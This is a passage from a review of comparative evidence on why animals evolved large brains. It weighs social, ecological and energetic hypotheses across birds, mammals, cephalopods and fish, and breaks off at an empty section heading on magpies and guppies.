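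### Did variable environments produce large brains or attract them?

A third idea, the cognitive buffer hypothesis, holds that large brains evolved because they help animals change their behaviour when conditions change. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) tested it with 4,744 museum specimens from 1,217 species. They used 15 years of satellite images to measure how much vegetation greenness varies within and between years across each species' range, and how long snow lies there.

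Among the 835 bird species that stay in one region all year, those in more variable environments had larger brains for their size. Environmental variation explained only about 4% of the differences in brain size that body size didn't explain, although among owls (21 species) it explained 44%. Sayol and colleagues also tested mating system, nesting in colonies and feeding in groups, and none of these three social measures predicted brain size.

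The correlation could have arisen because birds that moved into variable regions evolved larger brains there, or because birds that already had large brains were the ones able to settle there. Sayol and colleagues favoured the first explanation but could not rule out the second.

Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, tested both directions. They classed 1,288 resident species as having larger or smaller brains and as living in stable or variable habitats, then used the family tree to estimate how often lineages had switched between these states. If variable habitats drive the evolution of larger brains, lineages should switch from smaller to larger brains more often there than in stable habitats. They found no such difference, whatever cutoffs they used to define the categories. With most cutoffs,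 however, lineages with larger brains were more likely to move from stable habitats into variable ones.

The same researchers found that large brains do help birds cope with variable climates. In yearly counts of 126 North American species, small-brained species had less stable populations where the climate was more variable, while the populations of large-brained species stayed fairly stable. So the advantage of a large brain today need not be the reason it evolved.

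Fristoe and colleagues' reconstruction is limited because they inferred ancestral habitats from where species live now, and measured variation in climate and plant growth but not in the birds' own food. Parrots and hornbills, for example, evolved large brains in stable climates, but many of them have to keep track of where and when trees fruit, which varies. The analysis is therefore evidence against a variable climate being the usual cause of large brains, but it doesn't show whether patchy, changeable food was.

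Grouse and their relatives were an exception to Sayol's pattern, since many have very small brains despite living in highly seasonal places. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, showed that in the regions with the harshest and least predictable winters, resident birds tend to have either large or small brains, with almost none in between. The small-brained species, including grouse, have large bodies, produce many young and can live on buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are available all winter but require a large gut to digest. A difficult environment can therefore favour a way of life that needs very little flexible behaviour.

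### Carnivores

In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara ran the same models on 83 primates and 85 carnivores. Group size and social cohesion correlated with whole-brain size in primates, but neither appeared in any of the best models for carnivores.

The ecological results for carnivores are also weak. Chambers and colleagues conclude that ecology, especially home range, influences carnivore brain size, but in their tables home range was significant only for the cerebellum, in a sample of 38 species, and only in one of the two best-fitting models that included it. For the whole brain, the only significant predictor besides body mass was fertility, and species that bear fewer young per year had larger brains. A broader diet was associated with a larger brain in primates but a slightly smaller one in carnivores, though the carnivore result was borderline significant.

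The lack of a social effect may be partly due to how few carnivores live in groups, which leaves little variation to analyse. Finarelli and Flynn had earlier found that sociality and brain size were linked in carnivores only when the dog family was included. A comparison of problem-solving in carnivores also did not support the social-brain hypothesis.

### Whales and dolphins

Whales and dolphins are more promising for finding social effects, since many species hunt together, form alliances and learn calls from one another. *The social and cultural roots of whale and dolphin brains* (Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz, 2017) compared 46 species and found the largest brains in those that live in mid-sized groups. A curve that rises and then falls with group size fitted the data well, but brain size did not rise steadily with group size (p = 0.67).

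Fox and colleagues then sorted the species into three categories. After correction for body size, species in mid-sized groups had brains about 35% larger than those usually seen alone or in temporary gatherings, and species that form "mega-pods" of dozens to hundreds had brains about 12% larger. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for mid-sized groups runs from 4% smaller to 91% larger.

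A peak at medium group sizes makes sense if what matters is relationships between animals that know each other, because members of a mega-pod may meet many strangers. Dunbar originally supported the social-brain hypothesis by showing that larger groups go with larger neocortices. If a peak at medium group sizes also counts as support, the hypothesis becomes harder to test because fewer group-size patterns could contradict it, unless its supporters say beforehand where the peak should be.

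Fox and colleagues also scored each species for social behaviours such as group hunting, play and caring for another animal's young. Larger-brained species had higher scores, even after a correction for how much researchers had studied each one. But these species also ate a wider range of prey and lived across a wider range of latitudes, though the link with latitude was less clear. A large brain might lead to all of these traits, whatever caused it to evolve. Robert Barton, who worked on the 2017 primate study that compared two sets of field data, cautioned in Scientific American against inferring a cause from the correlation.

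### Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish

Cephalopods last shared an ancestor with vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. Most live alone, die after breeding once and give their young little or no care, and many eat their own kind. Yet cephalopods have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates relative to body size.

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, July 2026) analyzed all 79 cephalopod species with comparable adult brain measurements. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, basing them on a mathematical model in which solitary animals can evolve large brains if their surroundings are rich enough in food and reward individual learning.

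Species living on or near the seafloor had larger brains than open-water species, by an estimated 0.58 standard deviations of log brain size (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07). Species that live deeper also had smaller brains. Schooling species had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, by an estimated 0.26 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.60 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with a modest effect in either direction. Large-brained, solitary octopuses were not responsible for the schooling result, because it was similar among squid and cuttlefish alone.

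The seafloor result is good evidence that a lineage can evolve large brains without much social life. Michael Muthukrishna, who led the project and also worked on the whale study, said in LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026) that there is more than one path to intelligence. The result is weaker evidence against the current version of the social-brain hypothesis, which is about lasting bonds that schooling squid don't form. Basava and colleagues' prediction about sociality was also easy to meet, because a weak, absent or negative relationship with brain size would have satisfied it.

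The study also does not show which feature of the seafloor matters. Shallow seafloor habitats generally offer more calories and more complex surroundings than open water, so they could support a larger brain, create a need for one, or both. Basava and colleagues acknowledge that larger brains may instead have come first and let some species exploit these habitats.

### Fish, and comparisons between distant groups

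Comparisons of brain size can give different answers within a group of related species and between groups, perhaps because the causes differ. Bshary and Triki (2025), in *A fishy perspective on the social brain hypothesis*, point out that fish show advanced cognitive abilities despite having small brains. They accept that the social-brain hypothesis may apply within a group of related species, but think sensory and motor systems are more likely to explain the gap in brain size between ectotherms, which rely on outside heat, and endotherms such as birds and mammals, which produce their own.

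Suppose that, at the same body weight, social fish had brains 10% larger than solitary fish, social mammals had brains 10% larger than solitary mammals, and mammals had brains ten times as large as fish. A solitary mammal would then have a brain about nine times as large as a social fish of the same weight. Sociality would be associated with larger brains within both groups but would explain none of the gap between them.

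The relationship between parental care and brain size can differ between fish and birds. Basava and colleagues review a study of African cichlids in which females that raise their young alone have larger brains than females that share the work with a male. Shultz and Dunbar found the reverse association in birds.

### What recurs across lineages

Group size holds up worst as a predictor outside primates. It shows no relationship with brain size in carnivores and no consistent one in whales, and an earlier study of birds cited by Hardie and Cooney found none either. Shultz and Dunbar found that birds with strong bonds between mates had larger brains, but the largest bird sample did not show this pattern. However, a recent meta-analysis discussed by Basava and colleagues found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition overall. The relationship was no weaker outside primates, although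 nearly all the evidence came from mammals and birds.

Ecological predictors turn up in more lineages than social ones, but they are rarely the same from one lineage to the next. Diet matters in primates, feeding technique in birds, the range of prey in whales and living on the seafloor in cephalopods, while the evidence from carnivores is thin. Most of these could be described as food that takes skill or knowledge to get, but that description is fitted to results already known, and researchers who test several ecological measures are more likely to find one that works by chance. The link between large brains and slow reproduction is more consistent among birds and mammals. It has more to do with whether an animal can support a large brain than with what it needs one for, and it isn't universal, since cephalopods with large brains are short-lived.

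## Does the diet link reflect thinking about food or the energy to grow a brain?

Leaf-eating primates have smaller brains for their body size than fruit-eaters, and there are two explanations. One is cognitive demand, since keeping track of scattered, seasonal fruit takes memory and planning. The other is energetic constraint. Leaves yield little energy and need a large gut to digest, so a leaf-eater doesn't have enough energy to support a large brain, even if one would be useful. In *Brains and guts in human evolution*, Aiello called diet a "prime mover" if it directly selected for larger brains, and a "prime releaser" if it only removed an obstacle to them.

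Milton's spider monkeys and howlers fit both explanations. According to *ASPM and the Evolution of Cerebral Cortical Size*, spider monkeys have outperformed squirrel monkeys and macaques in memory experiments, as one would expect if a good memory helps in finding fruit. But howlers also have a larger gut and poorer food than spider monkeys, which fits the energy explanation.

### Where the predictions differ

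The two explanations do make different predictions about some other comparisons.

| Comparison | If finding food demands a larger brain | If energy limits brain size |
|---|---|---|
| Food that is hard to get but poor in energy | Larger brains | Smaller brains |
| Food that is easy to get and rich in energy | No reason for larger brains | Larger brains become possible |
| Habitats with long lean seasons | Larger brains, to find other foods | Smaller brains, because energy runs short |
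| Larger-brained fruit-eaters | More efficient routes between trees | No clear prediction |
| Parents that invest more in each offspring | No clear prediction | Larger brains |

The clearest test would be an animal whose food is hard to get but poor in energy. Few animals can live on such food, and those that work hard to eat usually have a rich diet, so either explanation could fit. Capuchin monkeys, for example, have very large brains for their size and spend about half the day searching for hidden food and extracting it, but their diet is also rich in energy.

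DeCasien's omnivores have smaller brains than her fruit-eaters. Many of them eat insects, which are a richer food than leaves, so energy alone would not explain the difference. If insects are as easy to collect as she suggested, these species are some evidence about food that is rich but easy to get.

Lean seasons seem both to limit the energy available to grow a brain and to favor larger brains that help animals find food. Isler and van Schaik's *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* distinguishes how seasonal a habitat is from how much an animal's energy intake varies over the year. Among lemurs, Old World primates and New World monkeys, species whose energy intake varied more had smaller brains. In the last two groups, however, larger-brained species also had steadier energy intake than their habitats would suggest, presumably because they were better at finding other foods. Primates in more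 seasonal habitats still did not have larger brains overall, so the benefit of flexible foraging did not outweigh the energy shortage.

*Smarter foragers do not forage smarter* (Hirsch, Kays and colleagues, 2024) compared the foraging routes of four fruit-eating rainforest species, two monkeys and two smaller-brained members of the raccoon family. The researchers tracked 42 animals and used drones to map their main feeding trees, *Dipteryx*. They measured each animal's daily route efficiency by dividing the time it spent active in these trees by the distance it travelled (*Why did primates evolve such big brains?*, The Conversation). The monkeys' routes were no more efficient than the other animals'.

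This result counts against the idea that larger-brained animals get more fruit for less travel, but it comes from only one comparison between a larger-brained and a smaller-brained lineage. The measure also doesn't account for how much an animal ate or what else it was looking for on the way.

*Where and what?*, an experiment with 14 macaques and capuchins, was more favourable to the cognitive explanation. The researchers fixed 36 boxes to trees and filled them with fruit, some in clumps and some scattered. When the fruit was the same everywhere, the species that normally eat more fruit more strongly preferred to start with the clumps. They also travelled more directly towards a goal. When the scattered fruit was better, the species no longer differed in their preference for clumps. The experiment included only three species, so it can't show that eating fruit caused the difference, let alone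 that it caused larger brains.

### Smaller guts for larger brains

Aiello and Wheeler (1995) proposed the best-known energetic account in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis*. A kilogram of brain uses about 11.2 watts at rest, over 22 times as much as a kilogram of muscle. In a 65 kg man, the brain uses 14.6 of the body's 90.6 watts, or about 16%. The brain of an average mammal of the same weight would use about 3 watts. Aiello and Wheeler found that the human basal (resting) metabolic rate was about normal for a mammal of our size despite this larger brain, so they looked for another organ that was using less energy than expected.

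Muscle uses too little energy to make up the difference. About 70% of it would have to turn into tissue that used no energy at all. The heart must be large enough to pump blood around the body, the kidneys must be able to concentrate urine, and the liver has to store and supply the brain's fuel. The gut has more room to shrink, because its size depends partly on how digestible the food is. Aiello reports that the human gut is 781 g lighter than expected for a primate of our size, while the brain is 850 g heavier. Multiplying each weight by the energy that the tissue uses gives

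energy saved by the smaller gut = 0.781 kg × 12.2 W/kg ≈ 9.5 W

energy used by the larger brain = 0.850 kg × 11.2 W/kg ≈ 9.5 W

In humans, the energy saved by a smaller gut almost exactly offsets the extra energy used by a larger brain. Across 18 species of monkeys and apes, those with larger guts for their body size tended to have smaller brains (r = −0.69). This trade-off would explain why leaf-eaters, which need large guts, have small brains. Aiello concluded that a large brain required a rich diet, but that diet need not be what selected for it. She allowed that the selection pressure might have been group size.

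In *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) tested the trade-off in a larger sample of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. They found no tendency for larger brains to go with smaller guts. They compared each organ's weight with the animal's fat-free weight, because fat stores can change an animal's weight a great deal but use little energy.

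However, the sample did not include humans, and the original hypothesis was about human origins. Jack Baker, a researcher at the University of New Mexico, made this objection in Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*. Isler and van Schaik accept that a smaller gut may still help explain how humans differ from other apes. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014) also found the trade-off in fish, across cichlid species in Lake Tanganyika, in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*. In the guppies that Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) studied in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, selective breeding for larger brains had also produced smaller guts. So a smaller gut can free energy for a larger brain, but this doesn't seem to be how mammals usually get that energy.

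The original puzzle of how humans fuel such a large brain also looks easier to solve now. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, cite evidence that humans use up to 800 kcal a day more than other great apes. If our bodies run on more energy, savings from a smaller gut don't have to supply all the energy the brain needs.

### Other ways to pay for a brain

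Isler and van Schaik had already proposed a broader account, the expensive-brain hypothesis, in *The Expensive Brain* (2009). It holds that a lineage can support a larger brain by taking in more energy, using less of it elsewhere, or both. The savings can come from movement, growth or reproduction as well as digestion, so a species with a large brain and a normal gut is consistent with the hypothesis.

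The brain also needs a steady supply of energy. An animal can't cut its brain's energy use during a lean month without risking lasting damage, and body fat can only partly replace food, because the ketones made from it can supply only about 60–70% of the brain's energy needs. The hypothesis therefore predicts small brains in animals that regularly go hungry. In their review, Heldstab and colleagues cite a study of 1,104 mammal species in which hibernators had smaller brains than their non-hibernating relatives. They also report that migratory birds and bats have smaller brains than species that stay put, and that among migratory birds, those that travel further have even smaller brains.

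A species can also save energy for a larger brain by reproducing more slowly. Larger-brained mammals generally grow up more slowly and have fewer young each year, and their longer lives don't fully make up for this. Isler and van Schaik argue that every lineage therefore has a "gray ceiling", a brain size above which its populations would breed too slowly to recover from a crash. They put the ceiling for apes at roughly 600–700 cubic centimetres. Human ancestors could have passed it because other adults helped mothers feed their children.

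They also tested how well such factors predict relative brain size in non-human primates. Maximum lifespan and diet quality together explained about 43% of the variation. Replacing diet quality with the stability of the diet over the year raised this to 51.5%, and adding newborn weight raised it to 79%. Adding group size and help from other adults raised it only to 82.5%.

The small role these figures seem to leave for social life may be an underestimate, because the social factors entered the model last and any overlap was attributed to the earlier predictors. Lifespan is also an odd measure of how large a brain an animal can support, since a large brain may be the reason it lives longer. Isler and van Schaik acknowledge this problem and say it also applies to diet quality, since a better diet may have made a larger brain possible or a larger brain may have helped the animal find better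 food.

Heldstab and colleagues go further in their review, arguing that better cognition can drive the evolution of larger brains only if it improves an animal's energy balance, or improves survival or reproduction enough to make up for the extra energy a larger brain uses. Foraging skills should therefore often lead to larger brains. Social skills should do so less often, except where they bring in food, for example when high-ranking animals eat first.

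The comparative evidence supports part of this argument, since hibernation and long migrations do seem to limit brain size. But the hypothesis can be hard to refute because it allows a lineage to offset the energy used by a larger brain in so many ways. Heldstab and colleagues report no consistent trade-off with the gut, the immune system or the testes across the animals studied, but the animals could always have saved energy somewhere else. The hypothesis is most testable where it predicts in advance how a particular group of animals should save energy.

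### Paying for a brain that doesn't work yet

The brain's energy needs are hardest to meet early in life. Isler and van Schaik put the brain's share of resting energy at over 60% in human newborns, against 20–25% in adults. A young animal has to fuel its brain before it has learned to find food well. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*. They argue that parents supply the energy, so a species' brain size depends on how much its parents can provide.

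In a 2023 study, Michael Griesser, van Schaik and their colleagues tested this in 1,176 bird species. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior described the study in *Clever birds need caring parents*. The researchers measured parental investment by whether chicks hatch helpless, egg weight, clutch size, how long parents feed their young and how many adults help. Their ecological measures included the energy and fibre in the food, how complicated it is to get, where the birds forage, whether they migrate and how variable their climate is. The social measures were pair bonds, breeding in colonies and group size outside the breeding season.

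Species had larger brains for their size if their chicks hatched helpless (altricial species), their eggs were large for their body size, their clutches were small or they fed their young for longer. Longer feeding was linked to larger brains only in altricial species, and smaller clutches only in precocial ones, whose parents invest mostly through the egg. Longer feeding gives each chick more energy and a larger clutch leaves it less, so both patterns make sense if that energy limits brain growth.

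Birds that foraged in trees and birds that didn't migrate had larger brains. Energy-rich diets were associated with larger brains only in larger species. Birds with lasting pair bonds tended to have slightly larger brains, but no social measure had any effect once the analysis included parental investment.

The researchers compared three models of relative brain size, all of which included body mass. The model with parental investment explained 50% of the variation, the one with adult ecology and social life explained 38%, and the one with both sets of predictors explained 57%. Ecology and social life therefore added only 7 percentage points to the parental investment model, while parental investment added 19 points to the other. The remaining 31 points can't be assigned to either set. Some of this belongs to body mass, but the rest could reflect parental care, the adults' way of life or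 both.

The researchers then used path analysis to compare possible causal orders. In the best-fitting diagram, hatching helpless led to a longer period of feeding, which led to a larger brain. Adult ecology and social life had only weak effects. A diagram in which large brains led to the birds' social traits and foraging places fitted the data less well.

This is the strongest evidence that differences in brain size among birds depend on who provides the energy for growth, but it doesn't show that longer feeding came first. If selection favoured a larger brain for some other reason, parents would have to feed their young for longer because the brain would grow slowly. Griesser and colleagues don't claim to separate the two explanations cleanly either, since they argue that a large brain also makes birds better parents by helping them find food and avoid predators. Van Schaik and colleagues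 caution that parental investment and adult skills might depend on the same mental abilities. In that case, parental investment could predict brain size better only because researchers can measure it more precisely.

Hardie and Cooney also found smaller brains in precocial birds, but developmental mode alone explained only about 1% of the remaining variation. That figure includes only what the other predictors couldn't explain, and their model didn't include egg size or feeding time. Still, the low figure is a reason not to treat the 50% as the effect of parental care alone.

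### From birds to other vertebrates

Van Schaik and colleagues extend the argument to vertebrates in general. Across many species, brain growth is fast while parents supply the young with energy and slows sharply when they stop. Most fish, amphibians and reptiles give their young little energy beyond what is in the egg, and they have much smaller brains than birds and mammals. Sharks and rays that nourish their embryos beyond the yolk have larger brains than those that don't, except among the heaviest species.

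The hypothesis also predicts that brain size should rise more steeply with body size in lineages whose parents provide more for their young. Altricial birds do have a steeper slope than precocial ones, but comparisons between classes fit the prediction less well. Van Schaik and colleagues cite slopes of 0.59 for mammals and 0.57 for birds, but reptiles, which provide much less, have a slope of 0.56. Sharks, rays and their relatives have the lowest slope, 0.41, even though many provide more than other fish.

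*Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) tested whether species with larger newborns have larger adult brains, using data from 2,580 species. Newborn size predicted brain size in mammals, birds and the shark group, but not in ray-finned fish, amphibians, reptiles or lampreys. The researchers think low body temperature explains these exceptions, because a cold brain works less well and uses a larger share of the body's energy. In a sample of 1,059 species, brain size increased with both newborn size and body temperature, and each had a stronger effect when the other was high.

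Basal metabolic rate had no direct effect on brain size in birds or mammals once the analysis included body temperature and newborn size. This finding counts against the simplest energetic explanation, in which any animal that burns more energy can support a larger brain, and fits better with the idea that brain size depends on how much energy reaches the young while their brains are growing.

### Why spend the energy on a brain?

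Extra energy makes a larger brain possible, but the brain must also benefit the animal enough to justify the energy it uses. An animal could instead store fat, grow faster or have more young. Some small monkeys use the energy to have more young. Isler and van Schaik report that in nonhuman primate species where other adults help mothers, the extra energy goes into faster breeding, and brains are smaller than in species whose mothers manage alone.

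Dunbar and Shultz think social life, rather than foraging skill, drove the evolution of large brains in primates. They point out that most primate species have no recorded foraging innovations while a few have many, which doesn't match the gradual differences in brain size across primates.

Supporters of the expensive-brain hypothesis reply that almost any animal would benefit from being smarter. If the benefits are similar across species, they can't explain why some species have larger brains than others, but differences in how easily animals can meet a brain's energy needs can. Group-living lemurs, for example, seem to face much the same social problems as monkeys but have smaller brains. This is a reasonable explanation of why species differ, but Dunbar and Shultz are asking a slightly different question. It also assumes that the benefits are similar across species, which nobody has measured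 directly. A grouse that lives on conifer needles all winter may have much less use for a larger brain than a parrot does.

If the energetic explanation is right, the ecological-intelligence hypothesis loses its best-known evidence. Leaf-eaters would have small brains because their food can't support larger ones, not because finding leaves takes little thought. Fruit-eaters could have larger brains without having evolved them to keep track of fruit.

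The idea that better foraging favours larger brains would still stand, and in one respect it would be stronger, because better foraging can supply the energy a larger brain uses. The extra 850 g of human brain in Aiello's comparison uses 9.5 watts, or about 200 kcal a day. Better decisions about food would meet that need if they brought in more than 200 kcal a day beyond the energy spent getting the food. Social skill has to bring some other benefit unless it also leads to food. There is a little evidence that foraging well early in life matters. Dunbar and Shultz cite a study of wild baboons in which females whose diets as yearlings were closest to the ideal lived longer and had more offspring, though it followed only six females.

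The hypothesis now needs evidence that, among species that get the same energy from their food, those whose food is harder to find have larger brains. Diet categories such as "fruit" and "leaves" are too coarse to provide this evidence. With mathematical models that explicitly include the energy that brain tissue uses, researchers can at least vary the energy in food separately from the difficulty of finding it.

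## Does a larger brain mean more flexible planning?

Most of the evidence so far is about brain size, but the two hypotheses are about what animals do with their brains. Milton's spider monkeys had to remember when distant trees would fruit, and Humphrey's social animals had to look several moves ahead. Both would benefit from planning, which means working out possible future actions, comparing them and taking the best one. If a brain can grow without getting better at planning, knowing why brains grew won't explain how planning evolved.

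### What brain size leaves out

Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, found that published brain and body sizes for the same bird can differ widely. They collected brain sizes for 1,473 species, 1,057 of which appear in more than one dataset. In the worst case, the range of estimates for the maroon-bellied parakeet overlapped with the brain sizes of 159 other species. One dataset lists the body mass of the blue-breasted fairywren as 0.98 g instead of 9.8 g, probably because of a typing error. Because Jerison's formula raises body mass to the two-thirds power, the error would make the bird's EQ 4.6 times too high.

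Hooper and colleagues then analysed 59 species of crows and their relatives. When they measured environmental variation by temperature, it had no significant effect on brain size, but resident species had larger brains than nomadic ones. When they used a broader measure, available for 46 species, environmental variation had a significant effect and residency no longer did. The environmental effect narrowly lost significance when they counted partly migratory species as residents (for its main component, p rose from 0.03 to 0.055). The estimated effects themselves hardly changed.

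Better data would fix much of this, but a more basic problem would remain, because the link between relative brain size and cognitive ability is unclear. DeCasien, Barton and Higham (2022), in *Understanding the human brain*, argue that brains of similar size can be large for different reasons. In some monkeys and apes, visual processing takes up more than half of the neocortex. Across primates, the sizes of two visual structures account for roughly 35–45% of the variation in relative brain size. So a fruit-eater might need a larger brain to spot ripe fruit among leaves and guide its hand to it, rather than to remember where the tree is. Both explanations are ecological, but only remembering the tree's location involves anything like planning.

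Comparisons between distant relatives are even harder to interpret. According to *Bird brains*, songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. Correcting for body size doesn't solve the problem. Capuchins have higher EQs than gorillas, but *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that their cognitive abilities do not follow the same order.

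Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, go further and reject the separation of thinking from sensing and moving. They point out that visual areas beyond the first stage of processing also contribute to attention and working memory. This weakens the objection that a brain grew "only" in its visual areas, because some of the extra tissue could help an animal plan. It also means that researchers can't infer how much an animal plans from the amount of tissue.

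*How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* reviews evidence that birds and primates with larger relative brain sizes use tools and innovate more often. But animals can also innovate by accident or through persistence, so counting innovations is at best an indirect measure of planning.

### Measuring parts of the brain

If particular regions support particular abilities, their sizes should be more informative than the size of the whole brain. DeCasien and colleagues draw on an analysis that compared the size of each of 33 regions with the size of the rest of the brain, in 17 to 58 primate species depending on the region. Larger groups and richer diets were both associated with larger visual areas in species active by day, and with larger areas for smell in nocturnal species. Diet quality predicted the relative size of the neocortex at least as well as social life did.

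The hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, tended to be smaller in species with richer diets. This fits Milton's argument less well, because if fruit-eaters have larger brains because they need a better mental map of the forest, we would expect them to have a large hippocampus.

The measure of diet quality explains part of this. It gives a score of 100 to a diet of only leaves and other structural parts of plants, 200 to one of only fruit and other reproductive parts, and 350 to one of only animal prey. Insect-eaters therefore score highest, but DeCasien and colleagues suggest that they need little spatial memory because they catch prey as they come across it. When the analysis compared diet categories directly, leaf-eaters had larger hippocampi than omnivores, but there was no clear difference between leaf-eaters and fruit-eaters. So the result doesn't show that finding fruit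 takes less memory than finding leaves, but it doesn't support the foraging explanation either.

Tests on closely related species give more support to the idea that foraging demands favour spatial memory. The most fruit-dependent lemur species in one comparison had better spatial memory than the most leaf-dependent one. Chimpanzees rely more on patchy food than bonobos do, and they also had more accurate spatial memory. Social life can favour spatial memory too. Solitary primates have relatively large hippocampi, perhaps because they have to find mates who live far apart.

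In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024), Bouret, Paradis and colleagues studied two regions more directly connected with planning. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex supports working memory, which an animal needs to keep a goal and the steps towards it in mind. The frontal pole, at the front of the brain, supports metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking. Bouret and colleagues expected it to help with both making complex plans and understanding what others are thinking.

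They measured both regions in 31 brains from 16 species, including humans, and tested 11 features of the animals' lives as predictors. The best model for each region and for the whole brain contained body mass, daily travel distance, and population density. The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations a brain measure rises when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

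| Brain measure | Daily travel distance | Population density |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Frontal pole | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.35 | 0.30 (not significant) |

An extra kilometre of daily travel was associated with a dorsolateral prefrontal cortex about 11% larger and a frontal pole about 17% larger. Bouret and colleagues interpret travel distance as a measure of foraging difficulty and population density as a measure of social complexity. They conclude that foraging influenced both regions, while social life mattered more for the frontal pole.

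The contrast between the two regions is weak. Their coefficients for population density are similar, at 0.38 and 0.30, and the first lost significance when the researchers removed any one of three species. The sizes of both regions also correlate almost perfectly with whole-brain size (r = 0.99). Once Bouret and colleagues added whole-brain size to the models, no other predictor had a significant effect. They defend using absolute sizes because the number of neurons in a region determines what it can do, regardless of the size of the rest of the brain. That is reasonable, but the results then give no evidence that the planning regions grew for different reasons than the rest of the brain.

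It is also unclear whether travel distance measures foraging. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, use the same variable to measure social demands. A larger group empties each patch of food sooner, so it has to visit more patches, and its members are more likely to drift apart on a long journey. Across baboon populations, groups were at greater risk of splitting up when they were larger and when they travelled further. Travel distance, the most reliable predictor in Bouret's data, could therefore support either hypothesis.

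### Self-control in 36 species

Researchers can avoid these problems by testing what animals do. MacLean and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, testing 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks (*The evolution of self-control*, 2014). In the A-not-B task, an animal learns to find food in one place and then watches the food move to another. It fails if it goes back to the old place. The squirrels and gerbils tended to make this mistake, according to *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014). In the cylinder task, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, and then faces a transparent one. It fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall.

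Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Species with more varied diets also did better, particularly among primates, but species in larger groups did not. These results support the ecological-intelligence hypothesis and the use of brain size as a measure of cognition.

Later work on birds complicated both conclusions. MacLean's sample contained few bird species. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains* reports that when another team tested more of them, corvids (the crow family) did about as well as great apes. This is a problem for explanations based on absolute brain size. The corvids' high neuron density may explain their performance. As for diet, *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes a study of pheasants in which the birds that did poorly on similar tasks had the broader diets.

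The tasks also demand less than the term "self-control" suggests. To pass the cylinder task, an animal only has to hold back a movement, as *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* acknowledges. Planning requires something harder, such as turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. Success in the A-not-B task can even depend on the body. Barton and Barrett cite experiments in which human infants who had failed the task passed it when researchers put weights on their arms or stood them up. Neither change should have helped the infants know where the object was.

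### A social reading of the same data

Dunbar and Shultz reanalysed MacLean's results and reached a different conclusion. They used principal components analysis, which groups variables that tend to rise and fall together. Among 14 primate species, A-not-B scores clustered with group size and daily travel distance, while cylinder scores clustered with the percentage of fruit in the diet. They infer that the A-not-B task measures an ability that helps animals hold a group together, and that the cylinder task measures reasoning about physical causes.

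The two tasks probably do measure different things. In separate data on seven species, five supposed tests of inhibition split into two clusters, with the A-not-B task in one and tasks that require getting around a barrier in the other. Averaging scores from all five into one measure of "self-control" would hide this difference.

The link to group life is less secure because Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for shared ancestry. They say earlier analyses found that the correction made no difference. But in MacLean's data, monkeys and apes scored above chance on the A-not-B task, while lemurs and their relatives did not. A single evolutionary change could therefore produce the correlation in a sample that includes both lineages.

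Dunbar and Shultz also apply their own definitions loosely. They distinguish simple inhibition, such as dropping one learned habit for another, from "strategic" inhibition, in which the animal gives up something now for a better option later. The A-not-B task seems to belong with the first, since the animal has already seen where the food went. They count it as strategic because scores on it rose with willingness to wait for a larger reward, but that pattern comes from the same seven species.

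Waiting is closer to planning than avoiding a transparent wall is, because an animal that waits has to act on a reward it can't have yet. In data on 13 primate species, they found that how long an animal would wait for a larger reward clustered with group size and travel distance, while fruit in the diet fell into a separate cluster. The problems of shared ancestry and of what travel distance measures apply here too.

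### Puzzle boxes and short-term memory

Carnivores are a useful check because they are only distantly related to primates. In 2016, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues tested zoo animals from 39 carnivore species with food-filled puzzle boxes scaled to body size. Species with larger brains for their body size opened the boxes more often. Neither social complexity nor manual dexterity predicted success.

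This is good evidence that relative brain size is related to success at solving an unfamiliar problem in at least one group of mammals. It is weaker evidence about planning, because an animal can open a box by pulling and biting until something gives way. A larger brain might help it try more actions, or remember which one worked, without helping it foresee the result.

Short-term memory is a more basic requirement, since an animal can't compare two plans if it forgets the first while considering the second. In 2022, ManyPrimates, a collaboration between research sites, published memory tests of 421 primates from 41 species. The animals saw food disappear under a cup and had to choose the right cup after a delay. Apes did best, followed by the monkeys of Africa and Asia, and closely related species tended to get similar scores. Ancestry accounted for much more of the variation than ecological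 or social factors did. The study could not fully separate these influences, because related species also tend to live in similar ways.

Specialised tests of memory can support both hypotheses. Among North American corvids, Clark's nutcrackers, which depend heavily on stored food, usually do better than other species on spatial tasks, while highly social pinyon jays do better on tasks that imitate social problems. This pattern is easier to explain if selection improves the skills a species uses most than if either way of life makes an animal more intelligent in general.

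### Magpies and guppies

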